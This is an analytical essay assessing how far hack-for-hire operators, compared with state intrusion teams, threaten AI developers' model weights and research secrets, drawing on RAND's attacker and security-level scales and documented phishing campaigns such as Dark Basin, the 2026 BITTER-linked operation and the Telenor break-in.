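# Hack-for-hire operators and state intrusion teams as threats to AI developers' model weights and research secrets

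## Hired hackers, state teams and the scale used to rank them

Hack-for-hire operators break into other people's accounts and computers for a fee, usually by phishing, which means deceiving a person into giving up a login or installing harmful software. Their clients may be companies, private individuals or governments. Developers of advanced AI models are an obvious target, since they hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments would pay for. These developers also face state intrusion teams, which are far better equipped. It is an open question how close a hired hacker could come to matching a state team against a well-defended AI developer. One view is that hired hackers mainly endanger the personal accounts of staff. Another is that some of them can work inside a company's network, and a third is that they matter most for what they pass on to states.

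Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The American research organisation RAND ranks attackers and defences on matching scales in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study points out that a thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and that the weights themselves might reveal the architecture. Research secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building models. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and notes that a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use one could still sell it to somebody who has them.

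### Who does the hacking

The Pall Mall Process (2024), an initiative that Britain and France launched to curb the commercial hacking trade, uses the term "commercially available cyber intrusion capabilities". *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) explains that the term covers spyware, software flaws and hackers-for-hire. About 100 countries have bought such capabilities, according to UK intelligence. The term is too broad for judging a threat, because the businesses it covers differ greatly in skill and in what they do.

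Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* draws a more useful distinction between surveillance vendors, which generally sell a capability for the customer to operate, and hack-for-hire firms, which carry out the attacks themselves. A hack-for-hire operator is therefore a firm or group that breaks into systems for paying clients, private or public, and delivers what it took. Google saw Indian firms take commissions from private investigators, who acted as intermediaries for whoever wanted the information, and some of the firms also worked with freelancers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Legal Futures, says such hackers work on commission and often steal information to give a client an advantage in business dealings.

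Hack-for-hire operators can be recognized partly by how little their targets have in common. In a single campaign, an Indian operator targeted an IT company in Cyprus, an educational institution in Nigeria, a financial technology company in the Balkans and a shopping company in Israel. Google observed that government-backed operations often have a clearer mission.

According to Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a commercial spyware vendor instead sells governments a package of exploits (code that turns a software flaw into access), the spyware itself and the servers that control it. The government customer picks the target, designs the campaign that delivers the spyware and then operates it. One leaked proposal from the vendor Intellexa offered the ability to infect up to ten phones at a time, along with a system for organising the stolen data, a maintenance plan and training.

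Some figures about spyware vendors are easily misread as describing hack-for-hire firms. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, and attackers prize such flaws because no patch exists to stop them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited during 2025 and, for the first time in Google's tracking, attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. But the vendors' customers are governments, and the count has no separate category for hack-for-hire firms, which in Google's account take advantage of *known* flaws when the chance arises. The National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that some commercial capabilities rival those of state-linked groups, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber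 tools and services*. That warning covers hackers-for-hire, but it also covers the sale of zero-day exploits and ready-made tools, and a phishing firm may have neither.

Private contractors who hack for a state are the hardest to classify. The Pall Mall Process counts people hired by states among its hackers-for-hire. In its later code of practice (Pall Mall Process, 2025), it asks governments to explore controls on researchers who contract with them, and ways to keep officials with offensive skills from misusing them after leaving government. Neither the code nor the earlier document distinguishes a contractor from an arm of the state. One workable way to do so is by how much the government directs the firm's work. A firm that takes one commission from a ministry between jobs for private clients is a hack-for-hire operator. A firm whose staff work full time on a government's orders belongs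 with the state intrusion teams, whatever its legal form. Some contractors will fall between the two, and for those it helps to ask whose tools and whose protection a particular operation relied on.

A state intrusion team is a hacking unit that a government runs or that works full time under a government's direction. It doesn't need to find clients or make each job profitable.

### The stages of an intrusion

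Security specialists call the full sequence of an attacker's actions a kill chain. The four stages that matter most for comparing hired hackers with states are first access, lateral movement, persistence and the removal of data.

An attacker gains first access when they can begin to act on an account or machine. Hired hackers usually get it by phishing. Google describes messages that imitate webmail notices or password resets and lead to a page the attacker controls. The attacker may be after a password or a session token, which keeps a user logged in and gives access to anyone who holds it. Passkeys and hardware keys resist phishing because they work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing the attacker can use to log in there. A zero-day can get an attacker in without a password, and in the most advanced cases without the victim clicking on anything, but someone has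 to find or buy the flaw.

Compromising one account or machine may nearly finish the job if the client wanted a person's email, but most of the work remains if the client wanted model weights, because a sensible company keeps those on servers and off its researchers' laptops. The attacker now needs lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised account or machine to others in the same organisation, usually gaining wider permissions on the way.

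Persistence means keeping access for weeks or years despite password changes, restarts and clean-ups. Hired hackers try to keep their access too. A Russian operator that researchers call Void Balaur generally kept reading a mailbox by authorising an ordinary mail program to open it. But Google notes that this kind of authorisation lapses when the victim changes the password, so it isn't full persistence. By contrast, Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese state-linked groups keeping long-term footholds in network equipment that defenders find hard to monitor.

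The last stage is exfiltration, or removing the data, and its difficulty depends on what the attacker takes. A mailbox downloads quickly, and a research secret may fit in a few sentences. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

With phone spyware, this sequence takes place on one device. Google lists five steps in a phone infection: delivery, exploitation, installation, collection and transmission of the data. None of these steps gets the attacker from the phone into a company's network. A spy may learn a great deal about an AI researcher from an infected phone, but would still need to get into the servers where the weights are.

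### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation by its people, time, money and existing infrastructure, and the figures are upper bounds.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; wholly untargeted attacks |
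| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; industrial espionage organisations; insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
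| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a team of ten but already has access. RAND put the two in the same class, OC3, because robust defence against either costs about the same. RAND also cautioned that the classes mark thresholds along a continuum, and that their titles, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, are only illustrative and the definitions take precedence.

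The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for hired hackers, and money explains only part of it. If "several months" means six, an OC3 operation has 60 person-months of labour and up to $1 million, or about $16,700 per person-month. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months and up to $10 million, or about $8,300 per person-month, which is half as much. The state team's advantage is its size and its access to resources outside the operation's budget. RAND mentions legal cover and the interception of communications. It also notes that states reuse the hacking capabilities they build, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. A very rich client could give a hack-for-hire firm $10 million, but only a state could give it the use of a country's telephone network.

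RAND paired the five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which describes a system that can probably stop the attacker of the same number. At SL5 the wording weakens, to a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Each level comes with a list of measures and includes everything in the levels beneath it:

- SL1 is roughly what a company gets from ordinary commercial products: multifactor login, access controls, standard security software and regular updates.
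- SL2 keeps weights exclusively on servers, demands hardware keys or similar for sensitive actions, and brings in outside testers.
- SL3 lets authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It also adds a programme against insiders, continuous monitoring and two independent layers of security, on the assumption that the attacker already has some access or tool that nobody foresaw.
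- SL4 isolates the storage of weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

A hardened company, meaning one with phishing-resistant login, managed devices, segmented networks and active monitoring, would fall somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on this scale. Hardware keys first appear at SL2 and continuous monitoring at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put network segmentation at the third level of their parallel scale for research secrets. The match is approximate, because a company can have all four protections and still lack much else that SL3 requires.

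### Where a phishing firm belongs

RAND does not place hack-for-hire firms by name, so any position for them on the scale is an inference. The nearest entry is "industrial espionage organizations", under OC3. Some firms would fit that description. Google linked former employees of two older Indian hacking companies to a new one, Rebsec, that openly advertised corporate espionage on its website. But an advertisement is poor evidence of skill, and OC3 means roughly ten experienced professionals working on one target for months. A phishing firm routinely spreads its effort over many unrelated targets, and many operators rely on phishing kits that anyone can download. One capable person with a few weeks and $10,000 could do such a job, which makes it OC2. RAND also puts capable groups in OC2 when they carry out lower-priority attacks, so the same firm can rank at OC2 for one operation and OC3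 for another.

The better firms arguably reach OC3. A group that Google traced to the United Arab Emirates built its own phishing kit, kept developing it for five years, and wrote a separate tool for downloading mailboxes. A lone professional seldom maintains standing infrastructure of this kind. Hack-for-hire firms therefore seem to fit best at OC2 for routine jobs, and at OC3 at most when a client pays for a serious effort.

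The "at most" is uncertain because the evidence covers jobs that firms have done, rather than the hardest target an operator could reach with its own skills, tools and budget. A firm whose clients only ask for mailboxes has no occasion to show what else it can do. Google is also unusually well placed to see attacks on email accounts, but would see less of a quiet intrusion into another company's servers. A few operators could therefore be more capable than they appear. This is still weak support for placing a hack-for-hire firm at OC4, because the definition of OC4 includes state resources, which a firm doesn't gain by being skilled.

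### What the 2024 scores measure

RAND then listed 38 routes to stealing weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and estimated how feasible each would be for each of the five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Because of how RAND produced these scores, readers can't use the OC3 ones to determine what a good hack-for-hire firm could do to an AI developer.

The scores rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It collected estimates, showed the experts the provisional results, and revised them after further comments and in-person workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" and not a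 true average. RAND discarded claims that evidence contradicted, such as that a class could not do something its members had already done. Views converged more on OC1 to OC3 than on the state classes, so the scores for hired hackers may be somewhat more reliable.

Each score estimates the likelihood that a single operation of a given class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Where a route consists of beating a particular defence, RAND assumed that the defence was present. For many routes, the attacker's odds should be worse against a hardened company, but the scores do not measure how much worse.

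Two other conventions raise the scores. The score for a class represents whichever member is most capable of that attack, and OC3 includes both ransomware gangs and senior researchers on the company's own staff. A high OC3 score for some route may therefore reflect what an insider could do and have no bearing on a phishing firm abroad. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so a stolen login that gives access to one useful system counts even when several more steps remain.

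By contrast, the convention of scoring a single operation understates what many attempts can achieve, and hack-for-hire operators make many cheap attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a hardware key that defeats the first phishing message will also defeat the next nineteen. Repeated attempts are more worrying against an average company with uneven defences.

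RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely stop an OC3 attack, but it built the security levels from the scores. A measure against a given route enters at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that route, with adjustments after more consultation. The claim that SL3 stops OC3 is a design goal that informed people consider reasonable. RAND did not test it by having attackers try to break into a company built to the specification, and it says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

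In its most direct comparison between the classes, RAND's study judged eight of the 38 routes likely infeasible for OC1, OC2 and OC3, with a score of 1, and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. On these judgements, only states could use about a fifth of the known ways to steal weights, even against a victim with only basic defences. RAND thought its assessments might well understate the threat, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years and some methods are unknown to the experts it asked. The count is also coarse. It treats any score above 1 as feasible, so it leaves out a route on which a hired team scores 2 and a state team scores 5.

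## The view that hired hackers mainly threaten personal accounts

Most of the hack-for-hire work that outsiders have observed involves stealing someone's correspondence. If that work is typical, hired hackers threaten the mailboxes, phones and cloud backups of an AI developer's staff, and seldom the servers that hold its model weights. Clients rarely ask for anything harder to break into than a mailbox, so operators who work one job at a time have little reason to prepare for harder targets.

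### What clients pay for

*Dark Basin* (2020), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, gives an unusually broad picture of one operator's targets. Citizen Lab linked the operator to an Indian company, BellTroX, and found that the operator had targeted thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. The financial sector came first in the sample, and the most prominent group within it was hedge funds, short sellers and reporters interested in the German payment company Wirecard. The operator also targeted corporate lawyers, energy executives, politicians, prosecutors, American climate campaigners and private individuals who seemed to be going through a divorce.

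These targets were often all on one side of a lawsuit, a campaign or a business deal. A client on the other side wants to know what they are planning and what they have told their lawyers, and much of that is in their email. Dark Basin emailed the climate campaigners at their private addresses as well as their work ones. It also emailed their relatives, including at least one child, which makes much more sense if the client wants to learn about people than if it wants a company's files.

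Lawsuits seem to be a large source of this demand. In a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), three members of the US Congress wrote that Indian hacking firms had targeted more than 1,000 attorneys at major American law firms to manipulate litigation. They also mentioned private equity and pharmaceutical companies but did not say what the hackers wanted from them.

Operators' advertising fits the same pattern. Google found a public website where the Russian operator Void Balaur offered to break into email and social media accounts, with a price list from 2018. Its targets included politicians and journalists, but also ordinary people in Russia and neighbouring countries with no connection to the organisations it pursued. The group in the United Arab Emirates concentrated on government, education and political organisations, including the Palestinian party Fatah.

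One of Google's findings counts somewhat against this view. A set of Indian hackers frequently targeted government, healthcare and telecom organisations in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain, and some of their fake pages asked for logins to Amazon Web Services, which rents servers to companies. Such a login can be worth much more than a mailbox to someone who wants a company's data. Google did not report whether the hackers obtained any logins or what they did next, so the finding shows that they were interested in company systems but not whether they could work inside them.

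### An experiment with hired account hijackers

In *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and Google tested the cheap end of the market. They tried to hire 27 services, which advertised in English, Russian or Chinese, to break into 34 Gmail accounts belonging to invented people. Each invented person had a strong random password, login codes sent by text message and plausible emails adapted from Enron's archive. Each also had a Facebook profile, a website on its own server and a spouse or colleague with a separate email address. The researchers wanted to give the hackers several ways in, and they monitored the accounts, phones and websites to see which ones the hackers would use.

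Only five of the services made a real attempt. Ten never replied, nine turned the job down and three were scams. Of the five, four relied on phishing, and the other sent a remote-access program that landed in the spam folder and didn't work. On average, a service sent about ten emails over one to 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government body, a stranger or the victim's associate.

Three of the five services got into an account, and a fourth delivered a password but never got past the text-message code. These results somewhat overstate how effective the hackers are, because the researchers often played a victim who clicks on the link and types in whatever the page asks for. The experiment provides little evidence of how often the services fool a careful victim.

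The services also ignored nearly everything else the researchers had set up for them. None attacked a website's server, wrote to an associate or tried to guess a password. The three that got into an account deleted Google's warning about a new login, downloaded the whole mailbox with Google's export tool, and never logged in again. This fulfilled the client's order, but because the order was for an account, the experiment can't show how the same people would have handled an order for a company's files.

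Two-factor login, which requires a code as well as a password, made the hackers' work harder but did not stop it. Two services first phished for only the password, then found they needed a code and sent new messages linking to pages that asked for both. One service raised its price from $307 to $690 after learning of the second factor. Mirian and colleagues concluded that hardware security keys would have defeated these phishing pages, but warned that wider use of keys might push the hackers towards malware.

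Google could also track the same three services' attacks on real people because all three logged in with the same automated tool. It found 372 targeted accounts over seven months in 2018, or about 13 a week. Google asked for a text-message code in 68 per cent of cases, and the attackers produced a valid one for only 34 per cent of accounts. They tried each account a median of seven times before succeeding or giving up. The true number of targets was higher, because the count excludes anyone who ignored the phishing message.

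These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much money the services had to invest. One of them charged $384 for a Gmail account in October 2018. If all 372 attempts had succeeded at that price, the three services together would have earned about $143,000 in seven months. By comparison, RAND's upper limit for a single OC3 operation is $1 million. The services also did not ask for payment when an attempt failed, and four of the five that made an attempt wanted no money in advance. An operator paid on these terms would be risking its own money if it spent months on a difficult target.

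That service's price for hacking a Gmail account had risen from $123 in 2017, and Mirian and colleagues suspected that better defences were part of the reason. Some other services turned down the job, saying they no longer hacked Gmail. So when the target became harder, these businesses charged more or dropped it, and there is little sign that they developed new skills.

This reasoning applies less well to larger operators. Mirian and colleagues thought that account hijacking might be only a sideline for the people they hired, whereas BellTroX had staff and a network of contacts among private investigators. Citizen Lab found that Dark Basin sent more than a hundred phishing messages to some valuable targets, and that the quality of its work varied a lot between groups of targets, possibly according to what the client paid. A client who pays more can apparently get more persistence and better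 research, but in the published record the extra effort mostly went into better phishing.

### The campaign exposed in April 2026

The most detailed recent case comes from linked findings that three organisations published in April 2026: Access Now, a digital rights group with a security helpline for activists and journalists; SMEX, a non-profit that does similar work in West Asia and North Africa; and Lookout, a phone security company. Lookout's *Beyond BITTER* (2026) describes a spying campaign that began in 2022 or earlier and was still running. Lookout believes that unknown clients hired either a hack-for-hire firm with ties to BITTER, a group suspected of working for the Indian government, or BITTER itself. The campaign is therefore probably an example of hack-for-hire.

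Lookout and Access Now found hundreds of domains that the operation had used since at least 2023, and 9to5Mac's *iCloud backups targeted in hack-for-hire operation using fake Apple pages* reports that Lookout's list contains nearly 1,500 web addresses. The attackers often kept the main domains in use for months while creating new addresses under them for particular victims.

The attackers usually first contacted the target under a false identity, posing either as a person on a site such as LinkedIn or as Apple Support in a text message. They then pressed the target to follow a link. The next step depended on the target's phone and on which account the attackers wanted.

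Owners of iPhones received links to fake iCloud pages, probably because the attackers wanted their phone backups. According to Lookout, this approach is common among attackers who lack reliable iPhone malware and a way to deliver it. Lookout contrasted the campaign with DarkSword, Coruna and Predator, stealthy phone-hacking tools that cost millions to develop. The use of phishing is only indirect evidence that the attackers lacked such tools, since even a well-equipped operator might prefer phishing if it was enough. But the campaign ran for years against people worth a lot of effort, and no iPhone malware turned up in it.

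Owners of Android phones were more likely to get ProSpy, spyware that poses as a Signal add-on or as a version of the messaging apps ToTok and Botim. ProSpy doesn't need a software flaw, because the victim installs it. It can then copy contacts, text messages, documents, photos, recordings and other apps' backup files, and a newer function picks out recently changed files. Lookout called the program relatively professional and found versions dating from August 2024 to March 2026, so somebody was paying for steady development. All ten commands it accepts collect data from the phone itself.

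The attackers used another method against Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Signal users can link extra devices to their accounts by scanning a code. The attackers showed targets such a code under some pretext, and scanning it linked the attackers' device to the target's account and gave them access to its content. Russian state hackers had popularized this trick in the preceding years. Hired hackers can evidently adopt a state team's methods quickly when those methods rely on deception, which requires no rare flaw or special infrastructure.

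#### Who the targets were and what happened to them

The investigators documented attacks on three people. Mostafa Al-A'sar is an Egyptian journalist who spent nearly four years in prison for his work and now lives in exile. Ahmed Eltantawy is a former journalist and member of parliament who tried to run for president of Egypt in 2023. The third, a prominent Lebanese journalist, has stayed anonymous.

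Al-A'sar nearly lost his account. According to Access Now, he entered his login after a message that seemed to come from Apple, but stopped when he got an alert about a login attempt from a distant place in Egypt. The attackers later tried his Google account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone calling herself Haifa Kareem approached him on LinkedIn about a job, obtained his email address and phone number, and invited him to a video call in January 2024. The link led to a genuine Google page asking him to give an outside app access to his account. Someone already logged in doesn't have to type a password on such a page, so a passkey may offer no protection there. A company can block the attack by requiring an administrator to approve outside apps, as Access Now recommends, but a private Gmail account has no administrator.

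That attempt failed too, and Eltantawy never responded to the messages he received. Lookout mentions in passing a "compromised account" with a login from Egypt, but Access Now, which handled the two Egyptian cases, says the attackers got into neither man's accounts. Access Now's version is more reliable because it worked directly with the victims.

The attack on the Lebanese journalist succeeded. SMEX's *Rotten Apple* (2026) dates it to 19 May 2025, when the journalist received a fake security warning in Apple's Messages app. The attackers took over the Apple account and added a virtual device to it, which could have given them continuing access to files, contacts, email and location. The journalist noticed and locked them out. The attackers tried again over WhatsApp on 21 and 22 May and failed, so they probably had the account for no more than about two days.

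SMEX then opened the WhatsApp links in a controlled environment and entered login details. The fake page rejected a wrong password and then a wrong code, accepting the correct one each time, all within 30 seconds. The attackers were evidently checking each entry as it came in. A one-time code does little to protect someone who types it into such a page, and the same was already true against the best services that Mirian and colleagues hired.

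The three known cases, one of which succeeded, don't establish a success rate, because people contact a helpline when they notice that something is wrong. They leave out anyone who was fooled and never found out, or who deleted the message and forgot about it.

Lookout inferred from the names of the fake sites that the attackers also targeted people in Bahrain, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain and possibly the United States. Some names imitated Bahrain's foreign ministry and defence force, Egypt's finance ministry, and Microsoft services that many offices use, so the attackers may have wanted work accounts as well as private ones. But the names show only whom the attackers were prepared to deceive, and the published findings don't trace any victim's login into an employer's network.

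#### Why a client with other options might still choose phishing

Eltantawy's case suggests that some people hire phishers even when they have access to better tools. Citizen Lab had already found that somebody targeted his phone with Predator spyware in 2021 and again between May and September 2023, and it attributed those attacks to the Egyptian authorities. The phishing began within weeks, in October 2023. Access Now did not have enough information to say which government, if any, had ordered it. If the Egyptian authorities did, they chose to pay for fake login pages despite having access to advanced spyware.

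Cost is one possible reason. Access Now's *Hack-for-hire* quotes a staff member of the organization who called phishing a cheaper alternative to spyware, or a complement to it. Deniability is another possible reason. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026), Ragheb Ghandour of SMEX argued that phishing through intermediaries is harder to trace, and that closer scrutiny of commercial spyware has made hired hackers more attractive.

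Even rich clients often choose phishing, which strengthens the argument from client demand and means that the jobs hackers do are an even weaker guide to their skill.

### Which cases come to light

Nearly all of this evidence began with an individual who noticed an attack and asked for help. Calls to Access Now's helpline started the 2026 investigation, according to CyberScoop's *Hack-for-hire spyware campaign targets journalists in Middle East, North Africa*, and the Lebanese journalist went to SMEX. Citizen Lab began investigating Dark Basin in 2017 because a journalist had received phishing messages. Google discovered the range of Void Balaur's targets while investigating an attack on a Russian anti-corruption journalist. Similarly, Scott-Railton (2022), a Citizen Lab researcher, told a US congressional committee that much of what is known about the abuse of phone spyware comes from victims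 who step forward.

Google and helplines are far better placed to see the phishing of individuals than a hired hacker moving between a company's servers. A company that discovers such an intruder can pay for a private investigation and has commercial reasons to keep the results to itself. The public record might therefore consist mostly of attacks on mailboxes even if hired hackers spent as much time on company networks.

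Dark Basin is a partial exception. It used a link shortener that numbered its links in sequence, so Citizen Lab could go through the numbers and collect 27,591 phishing URLs, many of which contained the target's email address. The list includes people who never noticed an attack and firms that would never have reported one, which removes much of the bias towards victims who seek help. The targets included banks, law firms and energy companies, and some of the fake pages copied the login systems of the target's own organisation. But a list of phishing pages cannot show what an attacker did after logging in, and it misses any break-in that began another way.

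The list also exists only because Dark Basin was careless. Its staff left their phishing kit's code publicly accessible online and tested their links with personal documents such as a CV. Investigators catch careless operators more often than careful ones, who are more likely to be skilled, so the public record probably makes the trade look clumsier than it is.

Lawsuits have led to the removal of some published information. The letter from the Office of Senator Wyden describes an Indian court order that forced Reuters to take down, worldwide, an investigation of the hacking company Appin. It also describes continuing suits against Google, Meta, Microsoft and *The New Yorker*. Reuters eventually persuaded the court to reverse the order. But Masnick (2026), in *hack for hire*, notes that many other publications had given in to similar demands, and that one was still running a redacted article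 two years after Reuters restored its own. A company deciding whether to name a hacking firm publicly would have to consider the cost of going to court.

#### Security firms also watch company networks

However, many security companies make their money by monitoring corporate networks, and they like to publish what they find. NortonLifeLock was investigating Dark Basin at the same time as Citizen Lab. Lookout could describe BITTER's earlier operations against military, energy, telecom and government bodies because researchers had been recording them for years. If hired hackers regularly moved through company networks, some of these firms should have found them, and there should be many published cases.

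The strength of this reply depends on whether a security firm would recognise a hired hacker. The telltale sign is a mix of unrelated targets. Citizen Lab first suspected that Dark Basin worked for a state, and changed its mind when it saw how varied the targets were. An investigator inside a single breached company sees only one target, so they might well blame a state or a criminal gang. Even with hundreds of domains to compare, Lookout could not decide whether BITTER or a separate firm with ties to it ran the 2026 campaign.

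A shortage of published cases is decent evidence that deep intrusions by hired hackers are not routine, but poor evidence that no hired hacker is capable of them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that investigators will detect a hired intrusion into a company, attribute it correctly and publish it. Ten such intrusions would then produce no published cases about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), but fifty would do so only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The figure of one in ten is invented, and a lower true chance would make the shortage weaker evidence, but the conclusion holds on any plausible figure.

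Past demand may also be a weak guide to the threat an AI developer faces. The typical client in these records is on one side of a dispute and wants to read the other side's email. A company seeking a rival's training methods would have more money and different aims. It might still find what it wanted in researchers' email, since they write to each other about their work, but a client who wanted model weights would find nothing useful there. The argument from demand holds as long as such clients stay rare or go elsewhere.

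### What disclosure would settle the question

Court records could show what clients ask for. Beaumont (2026), in *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*, reports on an American case that is providing information about who allegedly arranged the hacking of climate activists' email a decade ago. SEJ's *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target Exxon Climate Critics* (2026) raises the same possibility in its title. Invoices and instructions from several such cases would be more useful than a client's name. If clients had asked for company files and operators had refused or failed, that would be direct evidence of a limit on skill, but the limit would remain unknown if no client had asked.

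The companies that run business email and rent out servers could disclose more. Google's search for the 372 accounts is a good model because it started from the hackers' own tool and did not depend on victims coming forward. Microsoft, Amazon or Google could search business accounts the same way, using the fingerprints of known hack-for-hire operators. The companies would need to publish how many business logins the operators tried, how many worked, and how often the operators went on to a second account or a server. If hundreds of successful logins nearly all ended with a downloaded mailbox, the view that hired hackers mainly threaten personal accounts would be hard to dispute. Even a few well-documented cases of an operator moving on to a company's servers would show that the view does not hold for the whole trade.

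Both kinds of disclosure would describe jobs that hackers have already done. To find out what hackers could do, researchers would have to repeat the experiment of Mirian and colleagues with a decoy company instead of a decoy person, and hire them to steal a file from one of its internal servers. The company would need hardware keys, segmented networks and staff who behave realistically, and the researchers would have to approach the more expensive operators, who may not sell to strangers. The experiment would cost far more than the few hundred dollars per account that the original researchers paid.

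## The view that some hired hackers can work inside company networks

Some security companies that monitor business networks think hired hackers threaten companies as well as individuals. In August 2020 Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, described a group of probable mercenaries called DeathStalker and told businesses that they were more likely to face such a group than a state team. Bitdefender's *APT Mercenary Groups Pose Real Threat to Companies* makes a similar claim in its title. (APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's name for a skilled and patient intruder.) On this view, firms that use phishing to get into mailboxes are the low end of the trade, and more skilled groups break into company networks. Kaspersky and Bitdefender sell protection against such groups, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

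Running software on an employee's computer goes further than phishing for a mailbox, because the software can copy files, record typing and survive a restart. But it is only initial access, so the cases matter mostly for what the intruders did next.

### The break-in at Telenor

In February 2013 Telenor, a state-controlled Norwegian telecoms company, found that intruders were stealing the contents of its executives' computers. According to newsinenglish.no's *Telenor reports industrial espionage*, nearly 20 Telenor staff monitored internet traffic full time, and they detected the intruders when they noticed unusual traffic from the executives' machines.

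The intruders got in through emails that seemed to come from colleagues and trusted contacts. In *Operation Hangover*, Fagerland, Kråkvik and colleagues (2013) examined the malicious files for the Norwegian security firm Norman Shark. The first email had two attachments, a program disguised as a document and a document that exploited an already well-known flaw in Microsoft's software. Either one could install a small program that fetched others, including keyloggers, screen grabbers and tools that collected files. The intruders had prepared some of these tools for a single named user.

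They took email, files and passwords, and gained remote control of the machines. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023), which draws on Norwegian police files, says they took up to 66,000 emails from the chief executive, two personal assistants and a senior lawyer. Telenor's security director said the company discovered the attack quickly. One of the attached documents was named "220113". If that is a date, the intruders had access for about five weeks at most.

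The intruders were detected because they sent out so much data. If the emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, 66,000 of them would total 6.6 gigabytes, and a terabyte of model weights is about 150 times as much. The intruders also took other files, so the real volume was larger, but it was probably still tiny compared with a leading model.

Accounts of the intruders' skill differ. The security director thought that they had "massive resources", and newsinenglish.no's *Hacking plagues local companies* reports that the authorities called the intrusion the biggest and most sophisticated hacker attack ever in Norway. Fagerland and colleagues, who examined the code, rated the intruders' skill lower. The programs used in the first attack were barely disguised, and as far as they could tell, the group as a whole exploited only known flaws. It also left stolen data in folders that anyone could open.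 The code is better evidence than the victim's impression, since a company that has just lost its chief executive's email would prefer to believe that the intruders were highly skilled.

But the group was well organised. It had kept its servers and domains running for at least three years, and traces in the programs suggested that several developers worked on monthly assignments. Its staff and infrastructure seem to fit RAND's definition of OC3, even though one capable person could have carried out many of its techniques.

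The Telenor case provides little evidence of lateral movement. Several executives received malicious emails, so the intruders could have infected each computer without spreading from one to another. The material known to have been stolen was stored on those executives' computers. The stolen documents came from three continents, which isn't surprising for a company with most of its business in Europe and Asia.

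### Appin's order book

Fagerland and colleagues found signs of a connection between the Telenor intruders and Appin, a New Delhi company that began by teaching programming. The name "Appin" was in many of the malicious programs. When one of the domains that controlled them lost its privacy protection, Appin Technologies was revealed as the registered owner. They called this evidence circumstantial and allowed that somebody might have planted it. They also could not tell whether the attackers were working for clients.

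Jonathan Camp, who co-wrote the report, later told Reuters that Norman Shark had softened the wording to avoid legal trouble, and that the researchers privately had no doubt about Appin's involvement. Norwegian police traced the attack to four internet addresses in New Delhi but closed the case in 2016. Appin denied all wrongdoing, and lawyers for its co-founder Rajat Khare say the research did not implicate the company.

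The evidence that Appin took commissions is much stronger. Reuters obtained thousands of company emails and more than a year of logs from an online system where customers ordered break-ins, followed their progress and collected the results. The logs show 70 clients, mostly private investigators, and hundreds of targets. One of the investigators pleaded guilty to computer hacking in an American court and said in an affidavit that he had hired Appin. The security firm SentinelOne had high confidence that the material came from inside Appin's security arm, according to the copy of its analysis in Red Sky Alliance's *Elephant Hunting*. According to a notice on SentinelOne's *Elephant Hunting*, the firm took the analysis down in December 2023 because of a pending court order but stands by the findings. Khare's lawyers deny that he ever ran a hack-for-hire business.

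Most of the orders that Reuters describes were for email accounts. The order closest to a network intrusion targeted Aegis, a London security company. A customer using the alias Jim H wanted damaging material on Aegis, which he said was competing with his own client for a $480 million US Army contract. Even in this order, he called one executive's email a "top priority." Appin soon reported that it had broken into Aegis's network. A contractor's progress report to a paying customer is weak evidence, and "network" could mean one employee's computer. The case is still unusually relevant to AI developers because the customer wanted an advantage over a business rival in a contest for a valuable contract.

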